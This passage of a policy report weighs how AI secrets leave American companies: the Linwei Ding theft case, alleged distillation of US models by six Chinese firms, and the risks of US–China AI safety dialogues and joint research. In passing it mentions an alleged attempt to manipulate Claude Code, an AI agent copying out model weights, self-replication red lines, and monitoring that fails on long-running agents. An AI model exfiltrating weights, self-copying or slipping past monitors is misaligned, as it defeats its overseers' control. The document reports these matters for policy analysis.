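The lists are long enough that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to Science's *New NSF policy would ban almost all collaborations with Chinese scientists* (2026). *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that NSF would stop trying to balance each collaboration's risks against its benefits. This is nearly the opposite of JASON's advice in 2024 to assess risks project by project. NSF had not defined "collaboration" when it announced the policy, and the University of Kentucky warned its researchers that writing a paper with someone from a listed institution might count.

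John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants to extend the principle to every federal agency. On 19 May he introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a bill that would forbid the use of any federal research award for collaboration with listed organisations.

In July 2026, the Pentagon's own list named 130 foreign institutions, most of them Chinese, including the University of Science and Technology of China. The Pentagon acted on the list in August by ordering 30 universities to audit their partners. The universities had two weeks to end any problematic arrangements or risk losing funding. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence and said most of the council's members had already moved away from listed partners (Hollingsworth,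 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*).

By 19 October all 30 universities had complied. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Some were precautionary and involved institutions not on the list, so universities are now cutting more ties than the government requires. The Pentagon's figures do not show whether any partnerships had leaked anything.

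Such bans have one advantage over the China Initiative, since scientists can check a list beforehand and nobody has to prove intent. But like NSPM-33, they are tied to federal funding. An NSF-funded professor who wrote a public test for deceptive AI with a colleague at a listed Chinese university could break the new rule, while a company engineer at a privately funded workshop in Beijing would not.

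## How AI secrets have left American companies

Federal funding rules do not cover most of the secrets that critics of AI exchanges want to protect, because those secrets belong to private companies. Two accounts of how such companies have lost technology are unusually detailed. In one, a Google engineer copied more than 1,000 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese startups. In the other, American security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models. Neither involves a scientific exchange, which lends some support to the claim by defenders of exchanges that secrets are lost in other ways. But companies can detect copied files or suspicious customer accounts far more easily than careless remarks, so the known cases would probably look like this even if secrets also leaked at workshops.

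### The files Linwei Ding took

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps the chips in Google's data centres train large AI models efficiently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what he did, but it is the prosecution's version of events.

On 21 May 2022 Ding began moving confidential material to a personal cloud account. He copied text from Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

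Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. The secrets included the designs of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, and a custom network card, as well as the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

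None of this is safety research, and participants in a workshop on reporting accidents would have no reason to discuss it. It is also too detailed to pass on in conversation. An engineer could explain the data filter from the Singapore example in two sentences, but not the internal specifications of a chip. The case therefore supports the defenders on engineering detail, but not on secrets that can be explained in a sentence or two.

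Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, emailed Ding offering to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and met investors for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for startups, agreed to invest in return for a 7% stake. Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." He did not tell Google about either company.

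### How Google found out

Google had already taken many of the precautions that people now recommend to AI companies. It limited the most sensitive files to employees who needed them for their work, logged file transfers, and compared where people swiped their badges with where they logged in. It also limited network access for staff who travelled to China. But Ding's job required access to those files, and when he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at the office on three days so that he seemed to be at work.

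Google caught him because of an upload he made to a second personal account from China on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

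Google's systems had recorded Ding's activity, so its investigators could reconstruct the theft once they had a reason to look. They could not have reconstructed something he had said at a conference in the same way.

It is harder to tell what China gained. Zhisuan was still looking for investors six weeks before the FBI seized Ding's devices, so it probably had little time to build anything with the files. But someone else could have a copy.

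### The verdict and the judge's ruling

A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The trial lasted 11 days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, and the jury reached its verdict in three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

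To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Ding's lawyers argued before the trial that prosecutors should also have to show that the government had asked for the files, but Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument, Courthouse News reported.

Prosecutors had some evidence of that. In November 2023 Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese policies on developing AI. The next month he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he said his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo from the same month set out plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

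In April 2025, before the trial, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. After the trial he told government lawyers that the jury's finding looked like a "real stretch" (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). On 29 June 2026 he refused Ding a new trial but put off deciding whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit China, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports.

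On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria wrote that, at most, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023. The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

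The dates favour the judge's view, because Ding finished uploading the main batch of files more than six months before the presentation, the application and the memo. But prosecutors could reply that a man who plans to sell a government better computing knows that the government will benefit. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing. The appeal will depend on whether any reasonable jury could have reached the verdict on this evidence, the test that The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes.

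On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Xu Yanjun got 20 years, although his convictions over GE's fan blades were for attempts and conspiracy. The difference in their sentences probably has more to do with Xu being an intelligence officer than with how much either man obtained.

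The State Department took a harder line than the judge. On 19 October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, and accused Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from the theft. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and attributed the country's progress in AI to its own long-term research.

Whatever the appeal court decides, the public evidence suggests that the engineer wanted to get rich and used Chinese industrial policy in his sales pitch. Nobody needed to recruit him at a conference, and cancelling AI safety workshops would not have stopped him.

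### Distillation of American models

Ding needed a job at Google to get its files, but distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, requires only access to the other company's product. The technique is legitimate in itself, but the American government objects to Chinese companies using it on American models covertly and without permission.

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American AI models. The groups used proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

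The accusations became much more specific on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory naming six companies. The table below gives the main allegation against each, as reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). Claude is Anthropic's model, GPT is OpenAI's, Gemini is Google's and Grok is xAI's.

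| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of models' written reasoning and of data for reinforcement learning, and attempts to manipulate Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code |
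| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A billion tokens are roughly 750 million English words, or more than 80,000 hours of conversation at 150 words a minute. No workshop could convey that much, but most of those words have little value individually, and a single remark about a training method could be more valuable than thousands of them.

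CyberScoop reported that the agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out what it spent on data acquired through distillation. If they are right, Chinese companies have found a cheap and continuous source of American AI capabilities that does not depend on meeting anyone.

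However, this is one government's accusation against its main rival's companies, and the number of requests does not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from them. According to CyberInsider, the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity, which is a weaker charge than saying it directed the activity. The commerce ministry said in October that China's AI achievements have "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, but it was responding to the sanctions, not the advisory.

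Distillation works only on models that a company lets outsiders use, and it copies some of what a model can do without explaining how the company built it. In the Singapore example, the engineer mentioned over coffee that her company's monitoring fails after an agent has been running for four days. If the company has not released that agent, a rival could not reliably learn this by questioning its public models. Defenders of exchanges can fairly say that rivals can learn about released models anyway, but that argument does not apply to what companies are still working on.

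### What Congress asked the companies

On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They cited Ding's conviction, which still included the espionage counts, as evidence of Chinese spying on American companies. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from Banks's office, reproduces the letter.

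Their main worry was the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that contain its abilities. They compared losing the weights to losing a finished product rather than a blueprint. Weights are also the one valuable secret that a scientist certainly cannot give away in conversation, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

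The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 26 May. They asked how each company vets and monitors staff, whether it could protect its weights from Chinese attackers, how many people have access to them, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. One question was about a company's own AI agent trying to copy weights out or send sensitive information to China. None of the questions mentioned conferences, unofficial dialogues or joint research.

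In two questions about Chinese nationals, the senators asked how many each company employs, how many of them can access the weights, and which jobs are closed to them. They based these questions partly on a 2025 report that the MSS targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy and that people with family or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable to pressure. That pressure is real, but counting Chinese employees does not identify those under it. If a company responded by shutting Chinese staff out of important work, it could also push some of them to join Chinese rivals, taking years of know-how with them.

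In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If they are right, the public cases undercount the losses by every route, and probably by more for the routes that are hardest to detect.

### How the routes compare

The next table compares six ways a rival can learn from an American AI company. The entries are rough judgements, and the chance of detection depends heavily on the company and on how careful the collector is.

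| Route | What it mainly yields | How likely the company is to notice |
|---|---|---|
| An employee copies files | Designs, code and possibly weights | Fairly likely in the end, because computers keep records, but perhaps not for a year or more |
| A rival hires an employee | Experience, judgement and knowledge of what failed | It sees the person leave but not what he tells his new colleagues |
| Hacking | Files, messages and possibly weights | Uncertain, since a skilled intruder can stay hidden but usually leaves some trace |
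| Distillation | Some abilities of released models | Likely at a large scale, less so at a small one |
| Published papers | Methods that the company or its researchers chose to release | There is nothing to detect |
| Conversation | An idea, a hint about progress or a useful name | Very unlikely |

An exchange can contribute to leaks in several of these ways. Participants talk and often write papers, a rival can find people to hire, and a visitor's laptop may be easier to hack in a hotel than at home. The safest exchange is therefore one where people discuss published work and leave their usual devices behind, though a recruiter could still meet them there.

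Compared with the other methods, conversation is a poor way for a rival to get large amounts of material. It can't convey a chip design, a working program or a set of model weights. It works better for brief information that isn't public yet, such as the fact that a certain approach has failed. Hiring yields more of this knowledge and is often legal, but an experienced engineer is expensive to hire and has to agree to the move.

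The routes can also make each other more effective. Ding copied more than 1,000 files over almost a year. A thief who already knew which ten documents mattered could have copied them in an afternoon and left far fewer traces. A remark at a workshop might reveal which documents those were, or which engineer wrote them. Defenders who argue that secrets leak by other routes are therefore only partly right to treat those routes as substitutes for conversation.

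How much this matters depends on the secret. The risk-management workshop in the earlier example had an expected saving for the rival of only about one day, partly because there was just a 20% chance that the rival would not have learned the method elsewhere. The 20% makes sense for a method that a rival could find in a paper or work out from a released product. For a well-guarded method that the company has not used in any product, 90% might be more realistic, and the same workshop would then save the rival 0.135 months on average, or about four days. The saving is still small because the agenda keeps the chance of disclosure low. Without the agenda, the existence of other routes to the secret would be much less reassuring for a method of this kind.

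### Why a lack of public cases proves little

No allegation against Ding or the six companies concerns an AI safety exchange. Unless a leak at an exchange would probably have become public, the lack of such allegations does not show that exchanges are harmless.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that employees at American AI companies had stolen files 20 times, and that each theft had a 30% chance of leading to a public case. The chance of seeing no public cases would be 0.7 to the 20th power, or less than 0.1%, so the absence of public cases would be very strong evidence that there had not been 20 thefts.

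Suppose that 20 scientists had each given away something useful in conversation, and that each leak had a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that none would become public is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Someone who at first thought 20 leaks and no leaks were equally likely, and then learned that there were no public cases, should raise the probability of no leaks only from 50% to about 55%.

The 1% is a guess, but there are good reasons to think the true figure is low. A scientist who says too much may not realise it, and if he does, he has little reason to tell his employer. The listener can pass off what he learned as his own idea, and his laboratory might well have reached the same result without him. An intelligence agency that finds out may stay silent to protect its source. Peter Lee's disclosures in a Beijing hotel room came out more than 12 years later, when he confessed after failing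 a lie-detector test.

The lack of reported leaks doesn't support the critics either, because the record would look much the same with or without leaks and so can't show that they are common. Critics who treat the lack of reports as a sign of clever spying make the same kind of mistake as defenders who treat it as a sign that nothing leaked.

Companies could collect better evidence than the courts can. An employer could ask its engineers after every exchange what people had asked them, then compare the questions across trips. A single question about training data would mean nothing, but the same narrow question from different people at three workshops would be worth investigating, even if every engineer had declined to answer it.

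## Unofficial AI safety dialogues

Unofficial dialogues consist almost entirely of conversation, and companies rarely notice what their staff give away in conversation. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks on AI since 2023, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. What a rival could learn from these talks depends mainly on who attends. A former official may know what Washington is considering, and a professor may know which research looks promising, but only people who work with a leading AI company's unpublished methods know its capability secrets. The head of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies cybersecurity, told Defense One (2026) that counterintelligence needs rethinking because government is no longer the only one holding the keys.

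### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Former officials and outside experts discuss how AI might start a conflict that neither government wants, and how to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from using it for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

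David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in these dialogues, said on a Brookings podcast that they let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He said officials have little time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders for such work.

An intelligence collector could learn about American policy thinking from unofficial dialogues. If a former American official proposes a limit on military AI, the Chinese participants find out which ideas people close to Washington take seriously. This would help a Chinese diplomat prepare for a negotiation, but it would not help a Chinese laboratory train a model. Passing on such ideas is also part of the purpose of the talks.

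Tsinghua's centre has published an interim report on the dialogue, and delegates have written about it in public. Less is known about the practical arrangements. Brookings describes the dialogue's funders only as a diverse group, and on the podcast neither Edelman nor his host mentioned who pays for the talks, any security rules, or staff of leading AI companies.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

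The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), run by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, involve more people who could understand a technical hint. Since October 2023, leading computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

The participants publish joint statements, which list the signatories but not the donors. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Agreeing on such a limit reveals no secrets, but discussing how to test whether a system has crossed it is riskier, because someone may have to explain how close unreleased models come to doing so.

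The best-known Western signatories were academics. Guest and Williams note, in a passage on how Chinese AI companies' leaders view catastrophic risk, that the Beijing statement also had some corporate signatories. If the signatories were representative of the attendees, the Beijing meeting may have put Chinese companies' secrets at more risk than American companies'. But people can attend without signing, and a professor may have inside knowledge of a company's work. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, worked at Google until 2023, though much of what he knew about its methods was probably out of date by the time he attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025.

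### The Geneva meetings

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff of three North American AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, had held undisclosed talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The companies sent scientists and policy experts, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024), which summarises the report, says the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings, but does not say who paid for them.

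The participants discussed the risks of new AI systems, how to encourage investment in safety research, and technical cooperation. They planned later sessions on technical proposals for making AI systems follow laws and social norms. These proposals could be sensitive because some of the methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make a model more useful.

Of the three dialogues, these meetings give the most reason for concern, because people from leading American companies certainly attended. The exchange of information may also have been lopsided, since the large Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend and the Americans had little chance to learn from them directly. However, Tsinghua's scientists have some ties to Chinese industry. Z.AI, one of the six companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory.

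It is also unclear how closely governments were involved. Firstpost says the White House and British and Chinese officials supported the meetings, while Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* says only that they were briefed beforehand. Either way, the American government had a chance to warn the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere declined to comment, and neither account mentions a published statement or any rules about devices or confidential information. Neither reports a leak, but a careless remark in Geneva would probably never have become public.

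Guest and Williams also raise the concern that progress insight might make companies race harder and neglect safety. They cite two mathematical models that disagree. In one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more knowledge of rivals' progress makes a disaster more likely. In a later model, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. For example, a company that learns it is one month behind has a strong reason to skip safety tests if one month nearly decides the race, but much less reason if one month hardly matters. Guest and Williams consider the effect on racing too uncertain to be the main argument against disclosure, and give more weight to national security.

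### Chinese think tanks tied to the MSS

Some of the Chinese institutes that take part in foreign-policy dialogues have ties to the MSS, a problem that purely scientific meetings may avoid. The best-documented example is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) in Beijing, which American analysts have long identified as part of the ministry. Its researchers meet foreign scholars and write assessments for China's leaders. Foreigners have often met them knowing about the link, and an American who wants China's security officials to hear a message has an obvious reason to. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held talks with CICIR on cybersecurity for years.

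Alex Joske, an Australian researcher, argues in his book *Spies and Lies* (2022) that the MSS has used such institutes and other front organisations to influence foreign elites as well as to collect intelligence. One of his main examples is the theory of China's "peaceful rise", which he says MSS officers helped promote to foreign scholars and officials through the China Reform Forum.

The case of Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with heavy debts, is clearer evidence of intelligence collection. In 2017 a man who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences recruited him to pass on American secrets. The FBI said in a court filing that Shanghai's state security bureau used the academy as cover for its officers and used the academy's employees to spot and assess possible sources. A jury convicted Mallory in 2018, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

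No good public evidence shows that any of these institutes takes part in the three AI dialogues. Brookings' partner is a Tsinghua centre, and the best-known Chinese participants in IDAIS come from universities and research institutes. An MSS-linked institute is harder to rule out in the Geneva dialogue, because Firstpost and Il Sole 24 Ore name only Tsinghua on the Chinese side.

Keeping out CICIR would remove only part of the risk. An MSS analyst might arrive with prepared questions and know how to ask them casually, while a computer scientist who came to discuss safety probably would not. But MSS officers can question the scientist when he gets home. Joske's work is therefore a good reason to check who the Chinese participants are, but what is said at the meeting may still reach the MSS even if the check finds no links to it.

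### Senator Sanders's public panel

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, held a much more open exchange on 29 April 2026, a livestreamed discussion at the Capitol on the dangers of AI. The speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and two Chinese academics, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue and Zeng joined online at 7 a.m. Chinese time. The event lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

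Neither Chinese speaker is independent of the state. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, and Zeng is a member. Sanders also introduced Xue as a senior fellow at Brookings, an American think tank.

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* provides a transcript of the discussion. Xue said that international efforts to control AI were fragmented, and blamed geopolitical rivalry, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He described China's regulation as quick and adaptable but admitted that it had weaknesses. He rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China and called for "safe zones" where they could cooperate, for example on safety standards. Zeng said there was still no scientific evidence that anyone could keep superintelligence, meaning AI far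 more capable than people, from causing a catastrophe. He said his institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat and could match all of them to human behaviour.

The North American speakers revealed a little about the state of research. Krueger recalled asking a workshop of specialists whether anyone had worked out how to detect when an AI system is thinking about turning against people. Nobody had raised a hand. Tegmark said he had decided to stop working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because companies were much closer to building systems they could lose control of than to understanding them. Knowing that an experienced group had given up on an approach might help a rival, but Krueger said researchers universally acknowledged the problem he described, and Tegmark was discussing his own academic work, not a company's secrets.

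The format also prevented the other kinds of intelligence collection that worry critics. Xue and Zeng were in China, so they could not talk with the other speakers over dinner, and nobody had to take a laptop to a foreign hotel. The audience at the Capitol was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Anyone could watch the stream, so a Chinese intelligence officer watching it would have seen only what was available to the public.

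### What the panel's critics objected to

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI." He said the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. His objection was to foreign influence, so it would apply even if Xue and Zeng had learned nothing.

Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, went further and called Sanders "a threat to national security" in a Fox Business interview, according to Particle News. In the remarks that Crooks and Liars (2026), a left-wing blog, quoted, Crawford accused Sanders of embracing communism and brought up his visit to the Soviet Union, but did not mention any information that China might collect. Crawford's committee oversees the intelligence agencies, so he was better placed than most of the critics to explain such a risk.

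Senator Dave McCormick came closest to arguing that China could use the panel to collect intelligence. In an interview with Fox, he called the panel "crazy" because of China's history of espionage and intellectual property theft, and wanted extreme protection against Chinese infiltration of American technology. That history is a good reason to guard AI companies, but it hardly justifies canceling a public video call in which no company took part.

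Most of the other criticism also concerned influence. Representative Pat Harrigan complained on X that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table", Fox News reported. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that Americans should ask about AI's effects on children and jobs, but did not want the Chinese Communist Party involved in those discussions.

Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). This answers the complaint that merely talking to Chinese people is disloyal, but it doesn't fully answer Bessent. A president negotiating with Xi knows Xi represents China, whereas viewers may take a professor's advice as neutral.

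The journalist Robert Wright, writing in NonZero, suspected a commercial motive behind some of the attacks. Nathan Leamer, who had described Xue and Zeng as members of Communist Party-controlled organisations, runs Build American AI. The group is funded by a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. Sanders has proposed a halt to new data centres, which would hurt such investors. Wright compared the attacks to McCarthyism but conceded that Leamer had not tried to get anyone fired. Such a motive would not make the criticism wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence.

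The evidence on Chinese influence is mixed. Sam Lyman, a former adviser to Bessent, argued in an investigation that actors linked to China were amplifying American opposition to data centres. Domino Theory found that the investigation lacked rigorous independent research, and cited the China scholar Samm Sacks, who thinks Chinese state media are probably exploiting existing opinions rather than creating them. The North American speakers made the most alarming claims at the panel. Krueger put the risk of a catastrophe above 50% if nobody acts.

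Bessent's worry is still reasonable in principle, because Xue has an official role and China would benefit if the United States slowed down alone. Xue's institute, I-AIIG, also published its own account of the event, stressing how much the four experts agreed, so the Chinese side got some useful publicity. But the panel was public, so critics could hear what Xue said and argue against it. They would find it much harder to rebut the same advice if he gave it to a senator privately.

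### China's limits on its own experts

Chinese officials worry about the same exposure. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that these people would reveal China's progress, and that the United States might detain an executive as leverage in negotiations, as China believes happened when Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at America's request in 2018. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, turned down an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February.

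The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had since tightened its own rules, so that some employees could no longer travel abroad freely, and that its parent company was holding their passports. In April 2026 Harrigan said that China had stopped the founders of Manus, an AI startup, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. The restrictions of September 2026 therefore extended an existing practice.

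These measures weaken the assumption that only China gains from contact. The Wall Street Journal's account suggests that Chinese officials think Americans would learn something valuable, and some Western analysts agree. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that contact with a new Chinese AI safety organisation would give outsiders insight into how China plans to govern its most advanced systems. The measures do not prove that scientists leak secrets at dialogues, because China also restricts travel for political reasons, and in the Manus case it wanted to keep a company.

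The limits also affect who attends a dialogue. If China keeps its engineers at home and sends policy scholars abroad, a Western company that sends engineers will reveal more than it learns. The company can send policy staff instead, but then there may be no one at the dialogue who can answer technical questions about safety.

### Precautions for dialogues

Organisers can begin with the agenda. Besides governance topics, Guest and Williams recommend some technical topics with low capability externalities, meaning that research on them is unlikely to make AI systems much more capable as a side effect. They suggest discussing how to detect abnormal behaviour in a system, keep systems from seeking excessive power, and keep several AI systems safe when they interact. They also think the two sides could share technical details of tests for abilities that would help an AI system evade human oversight.

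It can be hard to tell in advance which topics are safe. Guest and Williams mention that interpretability research done for safety reasons seems to have helped other researchers build models that handle longer texts. They also say that discussing good company practices, such as outside audits and testing before release, carries little risk only if the speakers avoid unpublished technical details. In the Singapore example, the engineer could explain that her company tests every model before release, but describing a test that the latest model had failed would give away progress insight.

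Choosing who attends protects sensitive information better than setting an agenda, since a policy specialist cannot reveal a training method she has never learned. She may still know how far her company has got, so her employer should tell her what not to discuss. But some dialogues need engineers. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers by the American think tank IAPS, concentrates on meetings about catastrophic risks from advanced AI where most participants have a technical background. A company could compromise by sending a safety researcher who has no access to its main training work.

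Confidentiality rules give limited protection against intelligence gathering. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes a four-day meeting in Beijing as off the record, but lists the delegates and what they agreed. An off-the-record rule encourages people to speak freely by keeping their remarks out of the press. It does not stop participants from using what they hear, and a Chinese scientist could hardly cite it if intelligence officers questioned him. The rule could even help someone gathering intelligence if a Western engineer thinks it forbids her from telling her employer what people asked. Organisers should say explicitly that participants may report suspicious questions to their employers.

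Publishing delegates' names may help an intelligence officer a little, but it lets employers and journalists check for ties to the MSS and makes a secret trip like David Zheng's less likely. For a meeting that companies attend, the benefit probably outweighs the harm, because an employer that knows about the trip can prepare its staff and question them afterwards.

These precautions make a dialogue less spontaneous. A participant in the talks in Thailand told DefenseScoop that the whole point of Track 2 was to be open and candid. Participants can speak openly about policy, accidents and mistakes in regulation without discussing unpublished training methods, but they need to know which topics are off limits before they arrive, because they are unlikely to work it out when someone asks a friendly question over dinner.

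Geneva and Venice are safer than Beijing for a Western engineer's laptop, because Chinese intelligence officers have less control over hotels and networks there. But China's travel restrictions make it harder to bring its best-informed scientists to Europe. Organisers who want to meet them may have to go to China with empty devices or hold the discussion online. A video call removes the risk of a hotel room search, but the Chinese state can still listen, and the participants lose the informal contact that helps them build trust.

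## Joint research on AI safety

Co-authors work together for much longer than participants in a dialogue, and the Corson panel worried more about long contact than about lectures. But researchers usually intend to publish a joint project's findings, so a rival could soon read most of them. The danger is that partners will see each other's work before it is published, or learn things that were never meant to be published.

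### How much the two countries publish together

In 2021 American and Chinese researchers wrote 9,660 AI papers together, about five times as many as in 2010, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research. American and British researchers, from the next most productive pair of countries, wrote 3,560. Joint American–Chinese research on AI grew by about 3% that year, while joint research between the two countries in general was shrinking, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications.

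The rapid growth does not seem to have lasted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million AI publications, place the peak of international collaboration between 2017 and 2021 and call the years since then a "strategic bifurcation". For *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, WIRED's Knight used an AI coding tool to go through papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers involved both American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The share of joint papers therefore fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

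Bucknall and colleagues found that China is the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans working on AI safety, but their data only run to 2022. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI systems, uses more recent data and found only 13 American–Chinese papers, compared with 29 that Americans wrote with British colleagues, 17 with Canadians and 14 with Germans. The numbers are small and bias research may be unusual, but China is clearly not the main partner in every kind of safety work.

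The two countries do far more safety research separately than together. ETO counted 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety with an American author between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with a Chinese author. Chinese output grew by 365% and American output by 66%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* cautions that such counts are estimates, because they use a very broad definition of safety and rely on a machine-learning model to identify the articles. Even so, China would not be short of safety researchers if joint papers ended.

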